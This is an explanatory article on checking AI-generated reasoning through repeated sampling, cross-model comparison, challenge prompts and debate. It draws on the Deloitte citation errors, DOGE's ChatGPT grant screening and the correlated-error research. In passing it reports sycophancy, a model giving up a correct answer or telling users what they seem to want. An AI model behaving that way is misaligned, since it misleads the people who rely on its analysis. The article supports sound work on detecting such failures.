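# Cross-Model Validation, Adversarial Prompting and Structured Debate as Checks on AI Reasoning

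## What makes an AI inference brittle, and what a check can see

Cross-model validation, adversarial prompting and structured debate are three ways of checking the reasoning in text written by a large language model. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Companies and governments now use these models to read documents, weigh evidence and draft analyses that recommend what to do. An analysis can go wrong in its facts, which a reader can look up, or in its inferences, the steps that lead from the facts to a conclusion. Inferences are harder to check because the reader has to know what would count as a good reason for the conclusion. All three methods test a conclusion with another model, a changed question or an opposing argument, and record whether it holds.

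### Invented facts and bad inferences

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties, such as paused payments. Deloitte's 237-page report appeared in July 2025. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found references to nonexistent research and a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment in the report. In October 2025 the firm agreed to refund part of its fee. In a letter included in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (freedom of information), a deputy secretary asks the firm to repay the final instalment, A$97,587.11.

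Most of the documented faults are invented facts. The report cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It also attributed two sentences to a judge, misspelt her name and placed the words at paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. A journalist pointed this out in a query that the department published in a second batch of *Documents Released Under FOI*. In three places, the report gave the judge's case the citation of an unrelated migration case. Anyone with a library catalogue and a legal database could find these errors. Department staff checked the footnotes one at a time, marking each reference as accurate or as needing review.

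According to the journalist, the report also cited a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to justify a design principle for the computer system, although the article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality" in welfare. If that is right, the source exists but does not support the principle, and correcting the title would not fix the inference.

How much of the analysis came from AI remains in dispute. Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had separately agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte maintained that its corrections left every finding and recommendation unchanged, but Rudge argued in Tadros and Karp (2025), *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI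 in $440k report*, that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis. The published correspondence shows that AI had a part in the footnotes and the code analysis, but not that it drew the conclusions.

A lawsuit in New York offers a clearer view of bad inference because the ruling preserves both the prompt and the answers, which few such cases do. In March 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, used ChatGPT to sort grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had already awarded. For each grant, a staff member pasted in a short description and asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026). He did not define the term. The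 descriptions were genuine, so ChatGPT had sound facts to work from. Yet it answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, with a rationale that mentioned industry influence and waste management but not diversity. The judge wrote of an "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of these rationales, and conjectured that ChatGPT had supplied what its users seemed to want. Her ruling is not a general test of AI reasoning, because she struck down the grant cancellations on constitutional grounds (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*).

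### Two signs of a brittle inference

An inference is brittle if its conclusion changes when something irrelevant changes, or if its conclusion stays put when someone takes its support away.

Suppose an analyst asks a model why a town library is losing visitors. The monthly figures show that visits began to fall in May, just after the council closed a bus route in April, and the model attributes the decline to the closure. When the analyst supplies the same figures as a table instead of a paragraph, the model attributes it to the weather. The conclusion should not have changed, because the evidence is the same.

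Now suppose the analyst edits the original paragraph so that the fall begins in February, two months before the closure. This removes the only evidence that the bus route was responsible. If the model still attributes the fall to the bus route, its conclusion has failed to change when it should, which means the evidence it cited did not produce its answer.

Real cases are rarely this clear. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, counted 11 proposals for heating and cooling equipment among the humanities grants, of which ChatGPT flagged two. It justified flagging one, for the High Point Museum in North Carolina, by saying that better preservation would give access to "diverse audiences", a reason that would fit almost any museum. This suggests that irrelevant details affected ChatGPT's conclusions, but doesn't establish it, because the proposals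 differed and the other flagged one, for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, mentioned climate change. Testing this would require submitting the same description several times or changing only the museum's name.

A conclusion that doesn't change can also be hard to interpret, as the Deloitte report shows. The firm deleted more than a dozen references without changing any recommendation. If the recommendations depended on those references, at least one should have changed, but none had to if they rested on interviews and the code analysis instead. So a test for brittleness needs a person who can say beforehand which changes should affect the conclusion.

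### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Picking at random in proportion to these probabilities is called sampling, and each finished answer is one sample. If an answer depends on a single word, and the model gives "adequate" a probability of 70% and "inadequate" 30%, ten runs will produce roughly seven favourable answers and three unfavourable ones. A reader who asks once sees only one of these answers, usually worded as confidently as the others. Since each token also affects the ones after it, a chance choice in the opening sentence can lead to a different line of argument.

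A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a low temperature, it nearly always chooses the most probable one. Even at a temperature of zero, an online service may return different answers to the same prompt, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can vary with how the service groups users' requests. The provider may also have replaced the model since the last run.

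Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* gives the example of a chatbot that says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris but may eventually say Rome if a user keeps asking. Researchers at the University of Oxford call such arbitrary mistakes confabulations, and distinguish them from mistakes caused by wrong training data or failures of reasoning. Asking the question again has a fair chance of exposing a confabulation, but a model that has learned a falsehood will tend to repeat it.

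### Four cases, and how to score a check

Stability and correctness are separate properties, which gives four combinations. The table uses invented numbers for an analysis with 100 conclusions, 20 of them wrong. The check prompts the AI for each conclusion several times in different words and flags the conclusion if the answer changes.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable (flagged) | 12 | 18 | 30 |
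| Stable (not flagged) | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 62 stable and right conclusions need no attention, and the 12 unstable and wrong ones are the errors the check is meant to find. The 18 that are unstable and right are false alarms. Investigating them takes time but can still be useful, because the model may have reached a correct answer for weak reasons and could miss it on the next run.

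That leaves eight conclusions that are stable and wrong, and they are the hard case. Some will be self-consistent errors, wrong answers that one model gives again and again. A falsehood in the training data can cause them, and so can a misleading document in the file or a bad instruction. ProPublica described a DOGE script that marked a veterans' agency's contract for internet service as one to cancel, because the instructions to the model were unclear and conflicting. Repeating the run would do nothing about the instructions. (The agency told ProPublica that its employees review contracts several times before cancelling any.)

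Techniques in all three families can detect falsehood only indirectly, through a change in an answer, a disagreement, or a failure to respond to altered evidence. When two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. When they agree, both may be right, or they may share a mistake, which happens more often than chance would predict if their errors are correlated. Removing the evidence can catch stable errors in which the model was ignoring the evidence all along, but not errors in which it reasoned properly from a false document. To catch those, someone has to go outside the conversation to a primary source, a calculation or a person who knows the field.

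Researchers score checks by recall and precision, which can both be calculated from the same table. Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, here 12 of 30, or 40%. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. A check that flagged all 100 conclusions would have perfect recall but only 20% precision. DOGE's sorting of grants was somewhat similar, since by Rogelberg's count 1,057 of the 1,163 proposals that went through ChatGPT ended up flagged.

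F1 combines the two in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the table, F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1.00 = 0.48. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so the check that flags everything scores only 0.33. F1 also gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit the user. Someone approving a bridge design, for example, would accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. Accuracy is a poor substitute for F1 because a check that never flagged anything would classify 80 of the 100 conclusions correctly, while the check in the table gets 74.

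Many checks produce a score and let the user choose the threshold for flagging a conclusion. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures such a check across all possible thresholds. The curve plots recall against the share of right conclusions that the check wrongly flags. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

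The AUROC of the yes-or-no check in the table can be calculated by hand. Pairing each of the 20 wrong conclusions with each of the 80 right ones gives 1,600 pairs. The check flags only the wrong conclusion in 12 × 62 = 744 pairs. It flags both or neither in another 712, and each of these ties counts as half, which adds 356. The AUROC is therefore 1,100 / 1,600, or about 0.69.

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, but AUROC does not. If only five of the 100 conclusions were wrong and the check worked equally well, it would catch three errors and raise about 21 false alarms, so only one flag in eight would be correct. A check with a good AUROC on a test set full of errors can therefore raise mostly false alarms on careful work. Unflagged conclusions can also be wrong, as 8 of the 70 in the table are (11%, compared with 20% of all 100 conclusions).

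Measuring recall also requires knowing about every error, including the ones the check missed. Researchers therefore use questions with established answers or add mistakes to a text themselves. These planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes models make on their own.

### The three families of check

Cross-model validation means using a different model to answer the same question or review the first model's work. A June 2026 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, recommends that intelligence agencies use several AI models together with human judgement. The article gives its author's views, not the agency's. It recommends several models for their variety, because AI tools may steer analysts toward the most common interpretation, but it gives no figures on how many mistakes they catch. Measurement is needed to tell whether models differ enough to provide that variety.

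In adversarial prompting, the user keeps the same model and tries to undermine its answer. In a perturbation test, the user alters the input in a controlled way, as with the library figures, and compares the answers. A challenge prompt is a follow-up message in which the user doubts, contradicts or argues against the answer. The method comes from devil's advocacy, in which a colleague argues against the favoured view. The article in *Studies in Intelligence* recommends that agencies keep their human analysts practising devil's advocacy.

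A British police inspection shows what can go wrong without enough challenge. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, examined a report in which West Midlands Police defended a ban on visiting fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report included a match that never took place, an error one interviewee attributed to Microsoft's Copilot, and overstated what Dutch records showed about earlier disorder. Cooke's preliminary finding was that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation, and that the force should have challenged it more internally. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) endorsed the finding of bias and criticised the lack of basic checks. Both concerned police officers questioning one another. Challenging a chatbot is also vulnerable to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the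 view a user states, whatever its merit, so the model may abandon an answer that was right.

In one form of structured debate, multi-agent debate, several model instances read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote or converge. In another, judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a separate judge, human or model, decides between them. Advocates of judged debate, who come largely from AI safety research, want people to be able to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to attack, so that a judge who could not have found the flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out. This depends on the opponent finding the flaw. If both debaters accept the same false premise, the judge may never hear it questioned.

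## Putting the same question to several models

A reader who doubts a conclusion in an AI-written analysis can ask other models the underlying question and see whether they reach the same answer. The idea grew out of an older technique of asking a single model the same question many times.

### Asking one model many times

In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, a program puts a question to one model repeatedly and keeps the most common answer. As Till, Smeaton and colleagues explain in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), the vote helps with questions that the model gets right more often than not, where a single run might still land on a wrong answer. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for plausible but false output.)

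A vote picks an answer but doesn't measure how doubtful it is. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar presented in the same year, does. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

P(C) is the share of samples in group C, and the sum runs over all the groups. Samples are grouped by meaning because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings but the same answer. High entropy is a warning sign. If ten samples all call a scheme adequate, the entropy is 0. If seven call it adequate and three inadequate, it is 0.61 (using natural logarithms), and if all ten give different answers, it is 2.30.

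Both methods fail on self-consistent errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, that answer wins the vote and the entropy is 0.

### Errors that resampling misses

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these errors are. They took a model's most probable answer to a factual question and drew 15 more samples. If the answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions, ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of a larger model's mistakes.

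They then tested four types of error detector. One used the probability the model assigned to its own words, and another asked the model whether its answer was true. The others were semantic entropy and a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the numbers inside the model as it processes an answer. All four did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for probability, from 0.76 to 0.63 for the model's own judgement, from 0.88 to 0.46 for semantic entropy and from 0.92 to 0.79 for the probe.

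Semantic entropy does so badly on self-consistent errors partly because of how they are defined, since an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) acknowledges a similar circularity. In its tests, disagreement among repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on "flickering" hallucinations and only 0.34 to 0.55 on "ghost" ones, but the statistic that separates the two groups is closely related to disagreement. The results for the other detectors in *Too Consistent to Detect* are stronger evidence because those detectors don't compare samples. Even the probe, which uses the model's internal state, was less accurate on self-consistent errors.

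The case for asking another model rests on how seldom Llama 3.1 70B repeated Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen had made one. This low figure may partly reflect Llama's greater size and knowledge. It also excludes questions on which Llama gave a different wrong answer, though those would still produce a disagreement for someone to investigate.

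### Splitting the analysis into claims

A checker has to divide an analysis into parts before putting it to other models, because two ten-page reports will always differ somewhere. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents Finch-Zk, a program that compares each sentence of an answer with other models' answers to the same question. When the program judged each response as a whole instead, it caught 32% of the responses that contained an error, down from 53%.

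Finch-Zk splits text at sentence boundaries, which is easy to automate, but one sentence can hold several claims. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one sentence of an AI-written biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gives his year and place of birth and the subject, university and year of his doctorate. Only the university is wrong (he studied at Brandeis, not Berkeley), yet Finch-Zk flags the whole sentence. Splitting it further would isolate the error, but a model can't check a fragment such as "he received it in 1972" on its own. Each claim has to name its subject, place and period so that a model can assess it without seeing the rest of the analysis.

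Splitting an analysis into separate questions can also leave its inferences unchecked. "Visits to the library fell in May because the council closed a bus route in April" contains two facts and a causal claim. If the checker asks only about the facts, other models may confirm both, and the analysis will look sound even though nobody has checked whether the closure caused the fall. The causal claim needs its own question, with the evidence attached.

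### Wording the question

"Why did the bus closure reduce visits to the library?" is a leading question, because it assumes the conclusion the checker wants to test. A neutral version would give the monthly figures and the date of the closure, then ask what best explains the change and how strong the evidence is. The wording of the DOGE question about DEI favored a yes and did not define its key term, so several models could have given the same answer for the same bad reason.

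A yes-or-no question can mislead even when its wording is neutral. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models from four open families on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on a new version of each fact. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. A checker who asks only "Is it true that…?" may therefore get a yes for a claim that the same model would contradict if asked an open question.

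Open questions also have a drawback. The models in that study learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and when they were later trained on unrelated material, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to recognise it. Davidson and colleagues found the same gap between recognising and producing in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. On obscure facts, then, a second model may give a wrong answer because it can't recall the right one, which gives the checker a false alarm. To reduce this risk, the checker can start with the open question and, if the answers differ, ask the second model about each one separately. If it accepts both, its agreement is weak evidence.

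Finch-Zk also varies the wording automatically. It has seven versions of each prompt:

- the original
- the original with an instruction to think step by step
- a request for at least 1,000 words
- a paraphrase
- a version with added context in front
- a version with clarifying questions at the end
- a version broken into sub-questions

The last four come from a language model, so someone should read them before relying on the results. The added context in particular could bring in an assumption that the original question didn't make. (Paraphrases can also test a single model, which is the subject of a later section.)

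### Collecting and matching the answers

Each model should receive the question in a new conversation, with the same source documents but without the first model's answer. Including that answer would turn the exercise into a review of a finished text, which a later section covers. If a chat service remembers earlier conversations, the checker should switch that feature off. The checker should also accept "I don't know" as an answer and count it as neither agreement nor disagreement.

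More answers don't necessarily make a better check. In tests of Finch-Zk, the F1 score for finding false sentences was 48.8% with three samples, 50.0% with five, 49.2% with ten and 51.0% with twenty. Cost rises much faster than the score. On a set of graduate-level science questions, writing one answer with Claude 4 Sonnet cost about one cent, and checking it with ten samples cost 35 cents. Using three samples and a cheaper way of judging them cut the cost of checking to 8 cents.

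Next, the checker has to decide which answers mean the same thing. This is easy when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options. For free text, semantic entropy uses mutual entailment, which groups two answers together if each implies the other. This test can separate answers that many readers would say agree. For example, "the bus closure caused the fall" implies that worse transport caused it, but the reverse doesn't hold, because worse transport could also mean more expensive parking. A looser test, however, may treat "the closure was the main cause" and "the closure was one cause" as equivalent, and hide a difference that could change the recommendation.

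Finch-Zk gives this job to another language model, the judge. The judge compares each sentence with each sampled answer and labels the sentence as accurate, contradicted or neutral, where neutral means that the sample contains too little information to tell. These labels count as 0, 1 and 0.5. The program then takes a weighted average:

score = Σ (weight × label value) ÷ Σ weights

A contradiction has a value of 1 and a weight of 4, an accurate label has a value of 0 and a weight of 2, and a neutral label has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1. Suppose three of ten samples contradict a sentence, five support it and two are neutral. The weighted values add up to 3 × 4 × 1 + 5 × 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 13 and the weights to 12 + 10 + 2 = 24, so the score is 13 ÷ 24 = 0.54. Finch-Zk treats a score of up to 0.33 as accurate and one of 0.67 or more as a contradiction, so this sentence falls in between.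 If six samples contradicted the sentence and four supported it, the score would be 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75, and the program would flag the sentence as false.

Goel and colleagues tested the program on 847 ChatGPT responses in which people had marked the false sentences. It found 53% of those sentences, and 46% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 49.2%. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares an answer with samples from one model, scored 46.8%, and GPT-4 scored 35.4% when asked to judge each sentence directly.

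When Goel and colleagues took every sample from Claude 4 Sonnet instead of from four models, F1 fell only from 49.2% to 48.5%. But ChatGPT had written the responses, so even this version checked them against a different model. The test therefore shows that adding a third or fourth model helped little, but not how much a second model helps. Changing the judge mattered more. With Llama 4 Scout in place of Claude 3 Haiku, recall for whole responses rose from 53% to about 81%, while precision fell from 84% to about 73%. Deciding whether two texts contradict each other is evidently a large part of the problem, and someone checking by hand can expect to spend most of their effort on it.

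### Votes and entropy across a team

Self-consistency and semantic entropy extend easily to several models if the answers are short enough to group. Till and colleagues divide a fixed number of samples evenly among the models, pool all the answers, and apply the same vote and entropy formula to them.

Suppose one model answers "February" 12 times when the right answer is May. The entropy is 0, so the user gets no warning. Now suppose the 12 samples come from three models, four from each. One model still answers "February" every time and the other two answer "May". The shares are 1/3 and 2/3, so the entropy is 0.64 and the majority answer is May.

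Till and colleagues tried this with teams drawn from 15 models, on 11 sets of questions covering mathematics, science, law and general knowledge, with about 40 samples per question. They compared each team with its best single member, which got all the samples allotted to the team. This is a demanding comparison, because in practice nobody knows beforehand which member will do best. They selected 586 teams whose members had similar scores on a separate test and a high average. Of these, 92% had better accuracy than their best member, and 92% had a better AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The average gains were modest, at 1.3% in accuracy and 1.8% in AUROC. The teams all came from the same 15 models, so their results are not independent.

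The choice of members matters a great deal. Among 1,000 teams picked at random, 66% still beat their best member's accuracy, but only 8% beat its AUROC. Weak models often disagree when the strong ones are right. The vote can still be correct, but the disagreement raises the entropy of correct answers and makes them look doubtful. When members were matched in strength, but not required to be strong, detection was better in 68% of teams.

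Goel and colleagues' results also suggest that a vote helps the weaker models most. The team pooled answers from four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on 198 graduate-level science questions. The vote scored 73.7%, compared with 68.2% for Llama alone. In the run for Claude, the vote scored 71.2% and Claude alone scored 71.7%, a difference of one question.

A vote can also reject the right answer. If only one model answers a specialised question correctly and the others all make the same mistake, the wrong answer will win. Someone checking an analysis should therefore keep the minority answers and the reasons given for them. The checker can then use the disagreement to find what needs a closer look, without having to accept the majority answer.

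Pooled entropy mixes two sources of doubt, a model's own inconsistency and its differences with other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, separate them. They score how similar two answers are in meaning, where 1 is identical, and calculate:

- own inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
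- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the whole group of models
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − own inconsistency

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to the group's, its own inconsistency is 0.05 and the total is 0.60. Cross-model disagreement is the difference, 0.55. A model gets scores like these when it consistently gives an answer that the others don't.

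Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. In the 5% of cases where a model's own answers were most consistent, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Disagreement separated right from wrong answers less well as the model's own answers became more varied, so asking other models is most useful when the first model gives consistent answers. Disagreement was also most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions, and many questions in a policy analysis don't have one.

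### Measuring a second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper check in which the second model, the verifier, writes nothing. A program feeds it the question and the first model's answer, and reads off the probability that the verifier would have given to each token of that answer. If those probabilities are low, the verifier would probably have written something else. The measure is called cross-model perplexity:

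CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t))

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(token t) is the verifier's probability for token t, given the question and the tokens before it. A CMP of 1 means the verifier gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean it gave the tokens lower probabilities on average.

Suppose someone asks when the United States entered the Second World War, and the first model answers "In December 1942". Treat this as three tokens, to which the verifier gives the following invented probabilities:

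| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| In | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| December | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 1942 | 0.01 | −4.605 |

The logarithms add up to −4.934. Dividing by 3 and changing the sign gives 1.645, and exp(1.645) is about 5.2. If the answer had been the correct "In December 1941", and the verifier had given the year a probability of 0.90, CMP would have been about 1.16. One improbable token accounts for the whole difference, and in a long answer many unsurprising tokens would dilute its effect.

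A companion measure, cross-model entropy, uses the verifier's uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose. If the verifier assigns nearly all its probability to 1941, its entropy at that position is low, so cross-model entropy would miss the error that perplexity catches. Both measures require token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

Gorbett and Jana paired seven small open models from five families and used up to 2,000 questions from each test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy, and it did better in 12 of 15 pairs. MMLU answers are single letters, so cross-model perplexity on that test is one divided by the verifier's probability for the letter the first model chose.

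Results on the other tests were weaker. The table gives mean AUROC for pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the first model's by more than five percentage points. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions with or without a passage to read.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
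| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Verifier asked if the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Verifier's own answer compared | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

The last row shows the simplest check, in which the verifier answers the question itself and a program compares the two answers. It beat cross-model perplexity on all four tests, by a wide margin on mathematics. Perplexity takes much less computation, because the verifier only reads an answer instead of writing one. That matters to a company screening millions of replies, but hardly to someone checking a single report. The row for asking the verifier outright to approve or reject an answer shows that these small models did little better than chance, which is another reason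 to have them answer independently.

Cross-model perplexity fails when the verifier shares the first model's gaps. When Qwen 7B checked the equally accurate Mistral 7B on trivia questions answered from a passage, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. The measure can also penalise a correct answer because the verifier would have worded it differently. Gorbett and Jana never used a verifier less accurate than the model it checked.

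Their models had between 0.27 and 8 billion parameters, so the results do not establish how the measure works on frontier systems, the most capable models. Evidence on larger models comes from the methods that compare written answers. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated their test on short factual questions with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and report that adding cross-model disagreement again improved detection. Till and colleagues tested models with up to 141 billion parameters and found that stronger teams gained more reliably than weaker ones. All of these systems are now well behind the frontier. Newer models could benefit more if a higher share of their errors is self-consistent, or less if different models' errors have become more alike. The next section covers the second possibility and the effective number of votes, which measures how much independent information a panel of models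 provides.

### When disagreement is not an error

Models may disagree because the question was ambiguous. In "Is the library losing visitors?", "visitors" could mean people who enter the building, registered borrowers or website users, and the period could be a month or a decade. Two models that interpret the question differently can both be right. The checker can ask each model to explain how it interpreted the question, then define the terms and ask again. Even if the answers then match, the original analysis may need correcting, because its readers could misread the claim in the same way.

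The models may also have information from different dates, because one may have been trained on text that ends a year earlier than another's or may be able to search the web. A question about the current head of an agency can then produce two names, each correct at a different time. Adding "as of 1 March 2026" to the question and giving the models the same documents removes much of this disagreement. Agreement is weaker evidence here than it seems, because Davidson and colleagues' models confirmed outdated facts as well as new ones.

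Other questions depend on values. Whether West Midlands Police should have supported a ban on visiting football fans depends partly on what the Dutch records showed about earlier disorder, and models with access to those records can be right or wrong about that. It also depends on how much risk justifies keeping out supporters who have done nothing wrong. Two models could agree on every fact and still disagree about the ban without either making an error, and unanimous agreement would not show that the ban was right. The checker should split such a claim into two questions for the models, one about the records and one about the standard for a ban. If the models differ about the records, the checker should return to the documents, but the people responsible for the decision should choose the standard.

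## How much agreement between models is worth

When several models confirm a claim, it is more likely to be right than if only one had made it. How much more likely depends on how often those models make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the reliability of a majority vote depends on the number of voters. His jury theorem assumes that jurors choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each juror has the same probability of choosing correctly, and they decide independently, so one juror's mistake makes another's no more likely. If that probability is above one half, adding jurors makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

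If three jurors are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five jurors the figure is 94.2%, and with nine it is 98.0%. The theorem also implies that the majority is less accurate than a single juror when each juror is right less than half the time. If three jurors are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

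Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the jurors are independent. If nine jurors all took their answer from the same newspaper, their vote would be no better than one juror's. If jurors share only some of their mistakes, the vote can be less accurate than any one of them. Suppose three models each answer 30 questions and get six wrong, so each is right 80% of the time. Each pair of models gives the same wrong answer to three questions, which the third model gets right. These nine questions account for all the errors, and the majority is wrong on every one of them, so the vote is right only 70% of the time.

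N-version programming, proposed in 1978, relies on the same assumption. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, told them not to discuss it, and ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When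 they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were very similar. N-version programming is now attracting interest again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program.

### Two models, worked through

Suppose one model wrote an analysis and a second model checks it. Both answer the same 300 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones, and each model gets 60 (20%) wrong.

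If the two models' errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 20% of the first model's 60 errors, which is 12 questions. If each model picks at random among the three wrong options, they pick the same one on a third of those 12 questions, which is four. The second model is also wrong on 20% of the 240 questions the first got right, which is 48, so both are right on the other 192.

Now suppose the second model is wrong half the time when the first is wrong, and that when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time. They are both wrong on 30 questions and give the same wrong answer to 18 of them. The second model still makes 60 errors in all, so its other 30 fall on questions the first got right, which leaves 210 questions that both got right.

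| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 192 | 210 |
| Agree, both wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Disagree, both wrong | 8 | 12 |
| Disagree, only the first wrong | 48 | 30 |
| Disagree, only the second wrong | 48 | 30 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

These counts give the figures that a checker needs:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 4 ÷ 196 = 2.0% | 18 ÷ 228 = 7.9% |
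| Share of the first model's errors flagged (recall) | 56 ÷ 60 = 93% | 42 ÷ 60 = 70% |
| Share of its right answers flagged (false alarms) | 48 ÷ 240 = 20% | 30 ÷ 240 = 12.5% |
| Share of flags that are real errors (precision) | 56 ÷ 104 = 54% | 42 ÷ 72 = 58% |

The correlated check is still worth running because it reduces the chance of error in an agreed answer from 20% to 7.9%. But it misses 18 errors instead of four, and the checker has no way to notice. The correlated models agree more often, raise fewer false alarms, and have a slightly higher share of correct flags, so anyone choosing between the two pairs on those measures would pick the one that misses more errors.

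### How often models make the same mistake

The 60% in this example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option exam questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

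Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because exam writers pick wrong options that will tempt people who half know the subject. Even unrelated test-takers who both answered wrongly would probably choose the same option more than a third of the time. But the cause of the agreement makes little difference to someone using one model to check another, because the check misses the error whenever both models choose the same wrong option.

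Wrong answers matched more often between more accurate models. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies pick the same wrong option on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the link with accuracy. When the key is wrong, all the models that choose the correct answer are marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors because it makes fewer of them.

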